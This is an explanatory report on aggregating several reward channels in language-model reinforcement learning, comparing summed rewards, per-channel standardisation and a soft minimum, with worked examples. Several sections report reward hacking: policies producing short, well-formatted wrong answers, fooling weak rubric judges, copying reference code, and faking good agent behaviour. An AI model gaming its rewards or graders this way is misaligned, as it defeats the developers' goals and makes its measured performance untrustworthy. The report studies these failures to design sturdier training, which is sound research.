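# Combining several rewards with a soft minimum, and what happens when one of them is exploited

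## What goes wrong when several rewards are added up?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of a language model's training in which the model writes responses, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind of response that scored well. Developers usually want several things from a response at once, such as a correct answer, a format that other software can read, a tolerable length, and no dangerous content. They score each quality separately, then combine the scores into the single number that the training algorithm uses, usually by adding them. A soft minimum is another way to combine the scores, which gives the most weight to the lowest ones.

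### How a model learns from rewards

The model in training goes by the name of *policy*, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever picks the next action; here the actions are pieces of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one full training pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the policy writes a group of 16 responses. Each response earns a reward r, and the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares it with the rest of the group:

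A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A is the *advantage*. If it is positive, the update makes that response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others, so when all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The objective also includes a *KL penalty* (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, at first the model as it stood before this training. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small coefficient, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty constrained the policy only loosely.

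Rewards come from three kinds of source. A *rule-based reward* comes from a program that might compare a final answer with the known one or run code against test cases. A *reward model* is a separate neural network trained to predict which responses people, or another model standing in for them, would prefer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A *rubric judge* is a language model that checks the response against a list of criteria for that prompt and marks each one as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, a number between 0 and 1. A rubric score is therefore often a sum already, before other rewards are added to it.

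Each separate score is a *reward channel*, and the rule that combines them is the *aggregation*. DeepSeek used a simple aggregation for its first reasoning model, adding an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. It later added a score for the share of words in the intended language. Readers liked this change, but it slightly reduced the model's coding performance.

### Reward hacking

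A reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and *reward hacking* happens when a policy increases the reward without achieving what the developer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one while lowering that of the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the second result.

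This test is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards passes only if one of them is constant. Their definition therefore identifies when hacking is possible, and it is possible for nearly every real reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as hacking when it does worse on the true reward than a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalizes this second definition and calls it the less strict of the two.

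Nobody training a language model has access to the true reward, so experimenters use a substitute. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap between the scores of the judge used in training and those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. The sign of hacking is a gap that widens during training, since a constant gap could just mean that one judge is more generous.

### Adding first, or standardising first

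With several channels the usual aggregation is a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, where each R is a channel's score and each w a fixed weight. Developers often set unequal weights to mark some objectives as more important than others. With every weight at 1 the total is a plain sum. GRPO treats the total as if it were a single reward, which for the plain sum gives:

A = (Σⱼ Rⱼ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the summed score over the group. A channel whose scores vary widely affects the sum far more than one whose score is always 0 or 1. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call this scale dominance in *RVPO*, the paper that brought the soft minimum to this setting. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, also notes that components with high variance can dominate the rest, contrary to the intended weights.

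Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order of operations. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, first puts every channel on the same footing by computing a *standardised reward*, or Z-score, within the group, and combines the channels only afterwards:

Zⱼ = (Rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ, and then A = (1/M) Σⱼ Zⱼ

μⱼ and σⱼ belong to channel j alone, and M is the number of channels. (Liu and colleagues write a sum where Montero and colleagues write an average. With a fixed number of channels it makes no difference, because a last step rescales the advantages over the whole batch.)

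A made-up group of four responses shows the effect. Each response gets a helpfulness score, which has no fixed range, and a format score, which is 0 or 1. Response A is the most helpful and the only one that breaks the format.

| Response | Helpfulness | Format | Raw sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.01 | −0.17 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
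| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | −0.34 | 0.06 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.24 | −0.33 |

GRPO pushes the policy most strongly towards the response with the broken format, while GDPO pushes it towards B, which is nearly as helpful and follows the format.

Liu and colleagues point out that adding rewards can also hide how many of them a response earned. If there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the spread removes the difference. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. In their tool-calling experiment, where correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format was 0 or 1, the smaller of their two models produced the right format 80.7% of the time after GDPO and 76.3% after GRPO, averaged over five runs. It was also somewhat more accurate after GDPO.

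GDPO puts the rewards on a common scale but still averages them, so a strong score on one can cancel a failure on another. For example, a response with a Z-score of −1.5 on format and +1.5 on correctness averages 0, about the same as a response with a Z-score near 0 on both.

### When every reward is honest and one goal still loses

This cancelling is called *compensation*, and it can happen even when no reward is faulty. Montero and colleagues call the resulting failure "constraint neglect". Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) document it most clearly, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on mathematics problems using the plain sum of three reward channels, each scored from 0 to 1. Accuracy checked the final answer. Format required a reasoning block followed by an answer block and nothing else. Length gave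 full marks to any response up to 2,800 tokens (word fragments) and fell to zero at 3,000.

In the diagnostic run, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The two easy rewards, format and length, together climbed from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Their gain of about 0.70 was roughly four times the 0.17 loss in accuracy, so the sum still went up. The responses also became much shorter. The policy had learned to produce short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three, and these soon made up most of its output.

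To see why addition allows this, we can write each response's scores as a list in the order accuracy, format, length. A correct answer in the wrong format that runs too long is [1,0,0], and a wrong answer in perfect format that also runs too long is [0,1,0]. Both sum to 1, and the algorithm receives only the sum, so it adjusts the probabilities of the two responses in the same way. A short wrong answer in perfect format, [0,1,1], sums to 2 and so gets a higher reward than the correct answer.

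The effect then reinforces itself. Suppose that in a group of eight, seven wrong responses have the profile [0,1,1] and the one correct response has [1,0,0]. The correct response has the lowest sum and receives an advantage of −2.47, while each wrong one receives +0.35, so training pushes the policy away from the only correct response. Standardising each reward first does not fix this in this case, because the correct response has an average Z-score of −0.82 and the others have +0.12. A response that got everything right would still score highest under either rule, but as short wrong answers fill the groups, there are fewer such responses to reinforce.

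Five steps of one run would be weak evidence alone, but the final test scores of Yuan and colleagues, also from single runs, show a similar pattern for one of their two models. After training on the plain sum with GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 37.5% accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, down from 55.9% before this training. The mean of its three criteria, the measure that training maximised, rose from 46.0 to 75.4. The other model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved from 8.5% accuracy to 15.9%. It may have had less to lose, since it solved few problems before training. So adding rewards up does not always sacrifice the hard objective, but nothing in the sum prevents it.

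With the same three rewards, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did much better under GDPO, reaching 52.5% accuracy, though this was still a little below where it started. This fits what Liu and colleagues saw in their mathematics runs, which combined a correctness reward with a 4,000-token limit. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a small model reached the maximum length score within about 100 steps, and its correctness dipped over the same period. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it started to decline again after about 400 steps.

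The obvious reply is to change the weights. Liu and colleagues tried it on a 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, and the share of overlong responses barely moved. Only at 0.25 did the model clearly relax about length. Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy a weight of 1.5 and the other two channels 0.75 each, which lifted Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 37.5% to 45.9%. Some arithmetic suggests why the gain stopped there. With those weights [1,0,0] is worth 1.5, and so is [0,1,1]. Fixed weights change which profiles tie, and some very different profiles will always tie or come close. (Yuan and colleagues' own remedy is to let the weights adapt during training.)

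### When a score stops meaning what it did

*Exploitation* is a different failure, in which the policy has learned to raise one channel's score even when the quality that channel was built to measure is absent. In the mathematics run, by contrast, the format score was accurate, since the responses were in the right format.

When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training stage. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them hacked in large-scale training.

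Rubric judges have the same weakness, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured how it grows during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three much stronger models regrade the responses. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward rose sharply throughout, while the stronger models' score improved far less and levelled off. With a better judge in training, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The exploits were fairly simple. In about a third of the cases, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted a response that supplied only one.

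How soon a policy finds such a weakness varies a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, reports an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

Rule-based rewards can also be exploited. *Kevin* (2025), on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, describes small models that called or copied the reference implementation they were supposed to replace. Standardising within a group made this worse. When a task is too hard for the policy, the cheating responses may be the only ones in the group with any reward. In a group of 16, a single rewarded response gets an advantage of 3.75, whereas each success would get about 0.97 if half the group had succeeded, so training pushes harder towards a hack when it is rarer. GDPO standardises every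 channel in this way, so a rare success on an exploited channel can produce a large Z-score, which then offsets the response's failures on other channels when the Z-scores are averaged.

Compensation and exploitation need different fixes. In compensation, the neglected channel correctly scores low, but adding the scores hides this, so a better aggregation could in principle solve the problem. In exploitation, the faulty channel scores high, and no way of combining the scores can reveal the fault. A better aggregation can at most limit how much the inflated score raises the combined reward, and only if some other channel still correctly scores low.

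Sometimes no reward channel measures an important quality, so a soft minimum cannot respond when that quality declines. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against their stronger judge, judges using the rubric favoured the trained model, while judges without a rubric favoured the original, which was more concise and made fewer factual errors. The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness and the presence of particular content.

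### Letting the lowest score count most

Both failures happen because, under a sum or an average, a point gained on one reward offsets a point lost on any other, however lopsided the scores have become. The short wrong answer earned its two points because its format and length made up for its lack of accuracy.

Suppose instead that a response's score depended mainly on its worst channel, the *bottleneck channel*. The profile [0,1,1] would then rate far closer to an outright failure than to two-thirds of a success. Once format and length were in order, improving them further would add almost nothing to the score, and the only way to raise it much would be to get the answer right. An exploited reward would likewise have much less influence, as long as another channel still scored badly. The crudest way to do this is to take only the lowest score, which discards all the information in the others.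 Montero and colleagues instead replace GDPO's average with a soft minimum, in which every channel keeps some influence and the weakest have the most.

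## How does a soft minimum score a response?

A soft minimum takes the scores of one response on M channels and returns a single number between their minimum and their mean. Montero and colleagues apply it to the standardised rewards Z₁, …, Z_M:

SM_k(Z) = −(1/k) ln[ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−k Zⱼ) ]

The exponential in the formula turns each score into a positive number that is larger when the score is lower. Each one-point drop in a score multiplies its number by e^k, so the average of these numbers depends mostly on the lowest scores. The logarithm and the factor −1/k then convert the average back to the scale of the scores, so a response that scores c on every channel gets exactly c. The *inverse temperature* k, which must be positive, sets how strongly the low scores dominate.

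Suppose a response scores 2, 1 and −1 on three channels, and k = 1. The exponentials of the negated scores are 0.135, 0.368 and 2.718. Their average is 1.074, and the soft minimum is minus the logarithm of that average, or −0.071. This is about 0.74 lower than the plain mean of the three scores, 0.667, because of the one bad channel.

Each channel's Z-scores average zero over the group, and a response's soft minimum never exceeds the mean of its Z-scores, so the soft minimums average zero or less. Montero and colleagues therefore subtract the average over the whole batch and divide by the batch's standard deviation. After this step, a response at −0.071 can still have a positive advantage, in which case training reinforces it.

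Some versions leave out the 1/M. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to improve several properties of a drug molecule at once, uses −ln Σ exp(−Z). For the example, this gives −1.170, which is lower than the lowest score. The two versions differ by a constant, (ln M)/k, which subtracting the average advantage removes as long as every prompt has the same number of channels. In the rubric experiments of Montero and colleagues, the number of channels varied from 5 to 17. Leaving out the 1/M at k = 1 would have lowered scores on the prompts with the longest rubrics by 1.22 more than scores on those with the shortest, regardless of response quality.

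Because the inputs are Z-scores, a low score means low compared with the rest of the group. If every response breaks the required format, they all get a format Z-score of 0, so the failure doesn't lower any of them relative to the others. In the group of eight mathematics answers described earlier, averaging the Z-scores already put the one correct answer, which was too long and in the wrong format, below the seven short wrong ones. A soft minimum with k = 1 widens the gap, giving −2.07 to the correct answer and 0.06 to each wrong one, because the correct answer has two failures that are rare in its group.

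### Between the mean and the minimum

To see where the soft minimum can lie, write m for the lowest score and take exp(−km) out of the sum:

SM_k(Z) = m − (1/k) ln[ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−k(Zⱼ − m)) ]

No exponent is now above zero, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and the term of the lowest channel is exactly 1. The sum therefore lies between 1 and M, and the average between 1/M and 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/k gives a number between 0 and (ln M)/k, so

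m ≤ SM_k(Z) ≤ m + (ln M)/k

As k grows, (ln M)/k shrinks to zero and the soft minimum approaches the hard minimum. (This rearranged form is also the safer one to compute with, since none of its exponentials can overflow.)

The soft minimum equals m only when all the scores are equal, and it comes close to the upper bound when one channel is far below the rest. In the example at k = 10, the other two terms are e^−20 and e^−30, so the result is −1 + (ln 3)/10, or −0.890. The upper bound also rises with the number of channels. With 17 channels and k = 2, a response that fails badly on one channel can still score 1.42 above its score on that channel.

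When k is close to zero, exp(−kZ) is close to 1 − kZ. The average of the exponentials is then about 1 − kμ, where μ is the mean score, and its logarithm is about −kμ. Dividing by −k gives μ. So the soft minimum approaches GDPO's average as k goes to 0.

The soft minimum also never exceeds the mean for any positive k. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average exponent (Jensen's inequality). Taking the logarithm preserves this inequality, and multiplying by −1/k reverses it. In the example, the mean is the tighter upper bound until k reaches about 0.66, after which m + (ln M)/k is tighter.

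Between these limits, the soft minimum of a fixed set of scores falls as k rises. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) applies the same formula to the losses on individual training examples, with a parameter t in place of −k, and proves that the result increases with t.

### How much each channel counts

The derivative of the soft minimum with respect to one score tells how much that channel matters at the margin. By the chain rule, the factor −k from the exponential cancels the −1/k in front, and the 1/M cancels too:

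∂SM/∂Zⱼ = wⱼ = exp(−k Zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(−k Zₗ)

These weights are all positive and sum to 1. In the example at k = 1, they are 0.042 for the channel at 2, 0.114 for the channel at 1, and 0.844 for the channel at −1. The mean gives each channel a weight of one third. The ratio between two weights depends only on the gap between the two scores. Here the top and bottom channels are three points apart, so the bottom channel's weight is e³ (about 20) times the top channel's.

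The weights give the effect of small changes in the scores, but they shift over a full point. Raising the lowest score from −1 to 0 lifts the soft minimum by 0.762, because the channel's weight falls from its initial 0.844 as its score approaches the others. Raising the top score from 2 to 3 adds only 0.027. Under the mean, either change would add 0.333.

The training algorithm receives one number per response and does not take derivatives of the rewards, so the weights work by changing how responses compare. Suppose two responses to the same prompt have nearly the same scores and differ slightly on one channel. If both are weak on that channel, their advantages differ a lot and the policy moves noticeably towards the better one, but the difference almost disappears if both are already strong there. Each response has its own weights, so in the same group format can limit the score of one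 answer and correctness the score of another, without anyone deciding in advance which objective needs attention.

The weights therefore do not reflect which objective the developer cares about most. Montero and colleagues point out that multiplying a raw reward by a constant has no effect, because standardisation divides the constant out. A developer who wants safety to matter more than style has to scale the Z-scores instead.

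### Mean minus variance

For small k the soft minimum has a simple interpretation as the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement between the channels. Write each score as Zⱼ = μ + δⱼ, so that the deviations δⱼ average zero and their squares average σ², the variance. Then

SM_k(Z) = μ − (1/k) ln[ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−k δⱼ) ]

When every kδⱼ is small, exp(−kδⱼ) is about 1 − kδⱼ + k²δⱼ²/2. In the average the middle term vanishes and 1 + k²σ²/2 remains. The logarithm of 1 + y is about y when y is small, which gives

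SM_k(Z) ≈ μ − (k/2) σ²

This σ² measures how much a single response's scores differ across channels, not how much responses differ from each other. It is the "reward variance" in RVPO's full name, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization.

In the example σ² is 1.556, and the approximation compares with the exact value as follows.

| k | Soft minimum | Weights on the scores 2, 1 and −1 | Mean − (k/2) × variance |
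|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.289, 0.320, 0.391 | 0.589 |
| 1 | −0.071 | 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | −0.111 |
| 10 | −0.890 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | −7.111 |

At k = 10 the approximation is six points below the lowest score, although a true soft minimum is never below the lowest score. This happens because the penalty grows in proportion to k without limit. In this example, the approximation drops below the lowest score, −1, once k passes 2.14. The match at k = 1 is fairly good partly by luck. The largest kδⱼ there is 1.67 in size, which is not small, but the next two terms of the expansion, −0.12 and +0.15, mostly cancel.

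Variance is also the same whether one channel is far above the others or equally far below them. The scores −0.667, 0.333 and 2.333 are the mirror image of the example, with the same mean and variance, but their outlier is unusually good instead of unusually bad. At k = 1, the approximation gives −0.111 for both sets. The exact soft minimum gives 0.083 for the mirror image and −0.071 for the original, so it penalises the bad outlier more.

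The most practical difference is in the derivative. The derivative of μ − (k/2)σ² with respect to Zⱼ is (1/M)[1 − k(Zⱼ − μ)], which is negative for any score more than 1/k above the mean. At k = 1, the channel at 2 is 1.33 above the mean, so raising its score further would reduce the total. Raising a score never reduces the soft minimum, because all its weights are positive. Montero and colleagues also trained models directly on a mean minus a multiple of the variance, so in that variant the negative derivative can affect what the policy learns.

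### The other softmin

The name "softmin" is also in use for a different formula, which takes the weights above and computes a weighted average of the scores rⱼ:

S = Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ

The two are easy to confuse because S also equals the mean at k = 0 and approaches the minimum as k grows. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a weighted sum of this type to combine scores for the steps of a solution. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on generating modular code, lists versions of both formulas that favor the highest score as separate ways to combine the rewards of several samples.

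For the example at k = 1, S is −0.646, well below the soft minimum of −0.071. Its derivative is also different, because changing a score changes the weights as well as the number they multiply:

∂S/∂rⱼ = wⱼ [1 − k(rⱼ − S)]

This is negative whenever rⱼ is more than 1/k above S. In the example, the threshold is 0.354, and both of the better channels exceed it. If the top score rises from 2 to 3, S falls from −0.646 to −0.702, while the soft minimum rises from −0.071 to −0.044. S falls because the higher score reduces the good channel's weight, which leaves the bad channel with a larger share of the average. This penalty might be useful when the high score comes from reward hacking, but it also applies to real improvement because the formula can't distinguish the two.

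An identity that Li and colleagues give for losses explains the difference. Carried over to scores, it makes the soft minimum the lowest value that

Σⱼ qⱼ Zⱼ + (1/k) KL(q ‖ equal weights)

can reach for any set of weights q that are non-negative and sum to 1. The KL term is the same kind of divergence as in the KL penalty, here measuring how far q is from giving every channel the same weight. One can picture an opponent who chooses the weights to make the response look as bad as possible, but who pays a price for singling out channels. The opponent's best choice is wⱼ, so the soft minimum equals S plus the price, which is about 0.57 in the example. And because these weights are already the best choice, shifting them slightly changes almost nothing. Only the direct effect of a higher score is left, and that is never negative.

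The penalty also explains why the weighted average, S, reaches the minimum sooner. At k = 10, S is within a hundred-millionth of −1, while the soft minimum is still at −0.890, so values of k are not comparable between the two formulas. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) also finds that the weighted average converges faster when it compares the corresponding formulas for the maximum.

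### One response at a time, or an average over many

Montero and colleagues compute a soft minimum for each response separately. Averaging each channel over many responses first, then taking the soft minimum of the averages, can hide failures.

Applying the soft minimum to each response can separate two policies that have the same average scores. Suppose one channel measures helpfulness and the other safety, and a policy alternates between helpful but dangerous responses that score (1, 0) and safe but useless ones that score (0, 1). Its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), and the soft minimum of these is 0.5 for every k. The soft minimum of each response is only 0.38 at k = 1 and 0.07 at k = 10, and it approaches 0 as k grows. A second policy whose every response scores (0.5, 0.5) gets 0.5 by either method.

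The same problem arises in town planning. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to decide where to put supermarkets. Long distances are bad, so k is negative, which gives the largest values the most weight. In one example, half of a neighbourhood's 100 residents travel 1 unit to a shop and the other half travel 100. Averaging the distances before applying the formula gives 50.5, the mean, whereas applying it to each resident's distance gives 62.39.

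Averaging each channel over the responses before taking the soft minimum may be reasonable if the channels measure how satisfied different groups of users are and each user sees many responses. It is unsuitable if every answer has to be safe. With standardised rewards, it would also be useless inside a group, because every channel's Z-scores average zero there and the soft minimum would always be 0.

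### Where the formula comes from

Montero and colleagues name *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) as their inspiration. It studies a decision-maker who takes a series of actions with uncertain results and dislikes risk to a constant degree. Such a person has an *exponential utility* and values an amount x at −exp(−kx). The *certain equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the person finds just as good. Solving for it gives −(1/k) ln of the average of exp(−kx), which is the soft minimum formula. If the example's scores of 2, 1 and −1 were equally likely payouts, a person with k = 1 would pay up to 0.071 to avoid the gamble, even though its average payout is 0.667. RVPO in effect treats the channels of a response as the possible outcomes of a gamble.

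Economists arrived at the same expression as a measure of welfare in an unequal society. The *equally-distributed equivalent* is the income that, if everybody had it, would give the same welfare as the actual distribution. Horton and colleagues trace the exponential version to Serge-Christophe Kolm's 1976 work. Kolm's index of inequality, given in *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018), is the mean minus the soft minimum, which is 0.738 for the example.

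Montero and colleagues cite an earlier measure, published by Anthony Atkinson in 1970, that uses powers where Kolm's uses exponentials. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) describes how the two types differ. If all incomes double, the equivalent of Atkinson's type doubles. If everybody gets the same extra amount, the equivalent of Kolm's type rises by that amount. Kolm's type suits standardised rewards better, because they are often negative and powers of negative numbers cause trouble. To connect RVPO with the power formulas, Montero and colleagues have to replace each Z with exp(Z), which is always positive.

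In reinforcement learning, the formula is known from *mellowmax*, which Asadi and Littman (2016) proposed in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* for combining the estimated values of an agent's possible actions. They wanted something close to the maximum, so they used the opposite sign of k. They preferred mellowmax to the weighted average, then the usual choice, because a standard learning algorithm that used the weighted average on a two-state problem had two stable solutions and kept switching between them. Mellowmax rules this out because its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. The soft minimum shares this property, but the weighted average of the example lacks it, since raising the lowest score by 0.1 raises S by 0.114.

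## How much can a model gain by exploiting one objective?

A model that exploits a single objective can raise the soft minimum by only a limited amount, however high that objective's score goes. This limit follows from the formula alone, but only experiments can show how much it helps in training.

### The cap on one channel

Suppose the policy raises a response's score on channel i by x and leaves its other scores unchanged. In the formula, the channel's term exp(−kZᵢ) shrinks to exp(−kx) times its old size. Before the change, that term made up a share wᵢ of the sum, where wᵢ is the channel's weight. The sum therefore falls to 1 − wᵢ + wᵢ exp(−kx) times its old value. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/k gives

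gain = −(1/k) ln[ 1 − wᵢ(1 − exp(−kx)) ]

As x grows without limit, exp(−kx) vanishes and the gain approaches

cap = −(1/k) ln(1 − wᵢ)

Under the mean, the same change adds x/M, which has no upper limit.

If all the scores start equal, each channel has weight 1/M and the cap is (1/k) ln(M/(M−1)):

| Number of channels | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.446 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
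| 17 | 0.121 | 0.061 | 0.030 |

The caps are small for 17 channels partly because one channel out of 17 counts for little under any rule. A fairer comparison is with the rise in one channel that would add as much as the cap under the mean. At k = 1, that rise is 1.39 points with two channels, 1.12 with five and 1.03 with 17. As a rule of thumb, an exploit that starts from equal scores can't gain more than the mean would give for a rise of 1/k to 1.4/k points.

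The cap therefore matters only when a score can rise by much more than 1/k. With three channels at zero and k = 1, raising one channel by 1 point increases the soft minimum by 0.237, and raising it by 3 points increases it by 0.381. The gain approaches 0.405 as that channel rises without limit. The mean increases by 0.333 for a 1-point rise and by 1.0 for a 3-point rise. In the mathematics runs of Yuan and colleagues, where no reward could exceed 1, a soft minimum of the raw scores with k = 1 would give the short wrong answer [0,1,1] a score of 0.547, not far below its mean of 0.667. With k = 10, it would score 0.110.

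A reward that the designer adds outside the soft minimum has no such cap. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) describes a controller for a fusion device whose designers did this on purpose. They combined most of the objectives with a smooth minimum, because a weighted sum would have let the policy trade one objective for another. They then added a separate reward of 0 or 1 for reaching a particular operating phase, so that the controller would accept brief errors in the plasma's shape and position to get there. (Their smooth minimum is the weighted average described earlier, which limits exploits even more strongly. With three channels at zero and k = 1, raising one channel gains at most 0.157, at a rise of 1.16 points, and beyond that the gain shrinks back towards zero.)

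### When an exploit stops paying

Exploits often have a cost. For example, padding an answer to please one judge may make it less accurate and harder to read. Suppose that an exploit raises its own channel without limit and lowers every other channel by d. Lowering all the remaining scores by d takes exactly d off the soft minimum, so the net change is

cap − d

If d is greater than the cap, the exploit lowers the total, no matter how high the exploited score goes. Under the mean, the net change is (x − (M−1)d)/M, so the exploit raises the mean whenever x is greater than (M−1)d, and a large enough x can make up for any loss.

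Take an honest response that scores 0.5 on each of three channels, and an exploit that scores 3 on one channel and 0 on the other two. The honest response scores 0.5 under every rule. The exploit's score depends on k:

| Rule | Exploit (3, 0, 0) | Exploit with an unlimited first score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | no limit |
| Soft minimum, k = 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.811 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 0.381 | 0.405 |
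| Soft minimum, k = 2 | 0.202 | 0.203 |

Here d is 0.5 and the cap is (ln 1.5)/k, or about 0.405/k. When k is above 0.81, the cap is below 0.5, so the exploit loses however high its first score is. With a first score of 3, it loses once k is above about 0.69. When k is between 0.69 and 0.81, the exploit could still win with a higher first score. At k = 0.75, for example, that score would have to exceed 3.7.

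A severe failure on one channel is harder to offset than mild failures on several that add up to the same loss. Suppose an exploit takes a whole point from one channel and nothing from the other, instead of half a point from each. At k = 1, with an unlimited first score, the soft minimum is then 0.285 instead of 0.405.

If d is zero, however, the exploit always pays, although the gain may be very small.

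### When the exploited channel is the lowest

The cap on the gain from exploiting one channel depends on that channel's weight before the exploit, and the lowest-scoring channel has the largest weight. Suppose a response scores −1 on one channel and 1 on the other two, and the policy learns to fake the first score up to 2. The mean rises from 0.333 to 1.333, a gain of 1.0. At k = 1, the soft minimum rises from −0.141 to 1.237, a gain of 1.38, so the policy has more incentive to learn this exploit under the soft minimum than under the mean.

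The first channel has a weight of 0.787 before the change, so the gain is capped at 1.55, almost four times the cap when the scores are equal. The mean would give a larger gain than the soft minimum only if the exploit raised the first channel's score by more than about 4.5 points.

A higher k makes this case worse. The same move gains 1.19 at k = 0.5, 1.64 at k = 2, and 2.0 under the hard minimum, because the lowest score rises from −1 to 1. After the exploit, the channel's weight at k = 1 is only 0.155, so most of the training pressure falls on the other two channels, even though the response may still lack the quality that the exploited channel was meant to measure.

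This may be common. A channel's score stays low when its objective is hard to achieve honestly, and if a fallible judge scores it, deceiving the judge may be easier than improving. The soft minimum increases the reward for faking improvement on that channel exactly as much as the reward for real improvement. Its protection against exploitation therefore depends on the hardest objectives having the most reliable scores.

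### Several exploited channels

If the policy exploits several channels at once, their weights add up. Write W for their combined weight before the exploit. The same derivation gives

cap = −(1/k) ln(1 − W)

If all M channels start with equal scores, a policy that exploits m of them can gain at most (1/k) ln(M/(M−m)). With five channels and k = 1, the cap is 0.22 for one exploited channel, 0.51 for two, 0.92 for three and 1.61 for four. The cap rises faster than the number of exploited channels because fewer unexploited scores remain to limit the total. If the policy exploits all five, there is no cap. The break-even condition stays the same, except that d is now the loss on each unexploited channel.

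*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a tool-using agent, describes a reward that summed one term for correctness and four for good behaviour (grounding, cost, redundancy and the validity of actions). The model exploited the sum, because looking like a good agent was often easier than being right. The reward code had to infer grounding, cost and redundancy from the model's output, because the training software did not give it the real state of the environment. A policy that learned to write misleading output could therefore have raised several scores together. If it inflated all four behaviour terms, a soft minimum with k = 1 would allow a gain of up to 1.61, about seven times the limit for one term.

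Rubrics have a similar weakness when one model judges every criterion, as GPT-4o-mini did in the rubric experiments of Montero and colleagues. A style of writing that wrongly earned a high score on one criterion could do the same on others. If the judge makes the same mistake on ten of the 17 channels, the cap on the gain at k = 1 is 0.89, compared with 0.06 if it makes the mistake on only one.

### What standardising changes

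So far the scores could be any numbers. Standardising each channel within a group of G responses puts a limit on every score. Suppose one response is D above its group's mean. The other responses must then be D below the mean in total, and the spread is smallest if they share this equally. Even then the variance is at least D²/(G−1), so the response's Z-score cannot exceed √(G−1). That is 1.73 in a group of 4 and 3.87 in a group of 16. (If the variance formula divides by G−1 instead of G, as in this report's examples, the limits are 1.5 and 3.75.)

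Standardising therefore limits the gain from an exploit even under the mean. In the tool-calling experiments of Montero and colleagues, which used two channels, groups of 4 and k = 1, moving one channel from the group average to the maximum adds 0.75 to the mean and 0.49 to the soft minimum. With 17 criteria, groups of 16 and k = 2, the same move adds 0.22 to the mean and 0.03 to the soft minimum. Switching from the mean to the soft minimum thus reduces the gain by about a third in the first case and by more than 80% in the second.

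An extreme score also makes the other responses' Z-scores nearly equal. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 100 on a channel, their Z-scores are −0.52, −0.50, −0.48 and 1.50. Raising the 100 to 1,000 would hardly change these Z-scores.

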